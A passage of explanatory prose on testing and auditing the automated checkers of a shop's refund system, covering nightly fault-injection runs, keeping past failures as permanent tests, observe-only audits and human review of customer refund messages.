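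Some changes happen outside the shop, and the payment service may not announce them, so it helps to run a small version of the experiment every night. If an update turns the read-back into a pure echo, a single blocked refund will reveal it. If the update only raises the miss rate to 20%, five blocked refunds have a 67% chance of producing at least one miss, and ten over two nights have an 89% chance. The nightly run should also disconnect each sensor once.

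Every real failure should become a permanent test. Song and colleagues kept the situations that had exposed the 61 defects and tested the repaired checkers on them. They also tested the checkers on 1,233 successful expert demonstrations, to make sure the repairs had not caused correct work to fail. A shop can likewise test its checker on a refund that once went to the wrong order and on a set of ordinary refunds.

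The audit should only observe the live system. One of Wu's audit programs also corrected the job schedule when it found a difference, and a bug in the program created duplicate entries three times. The auditor should introduce faults only in the test environment and confirm after each run that the blocks are gone.

Because repeated trials cover only known failures, someone also needs to keep reading the messages customers receive. If that person finds a refund message that looks wrong, the auditor can reproduce the case in the test environment and add it to the nightly run.
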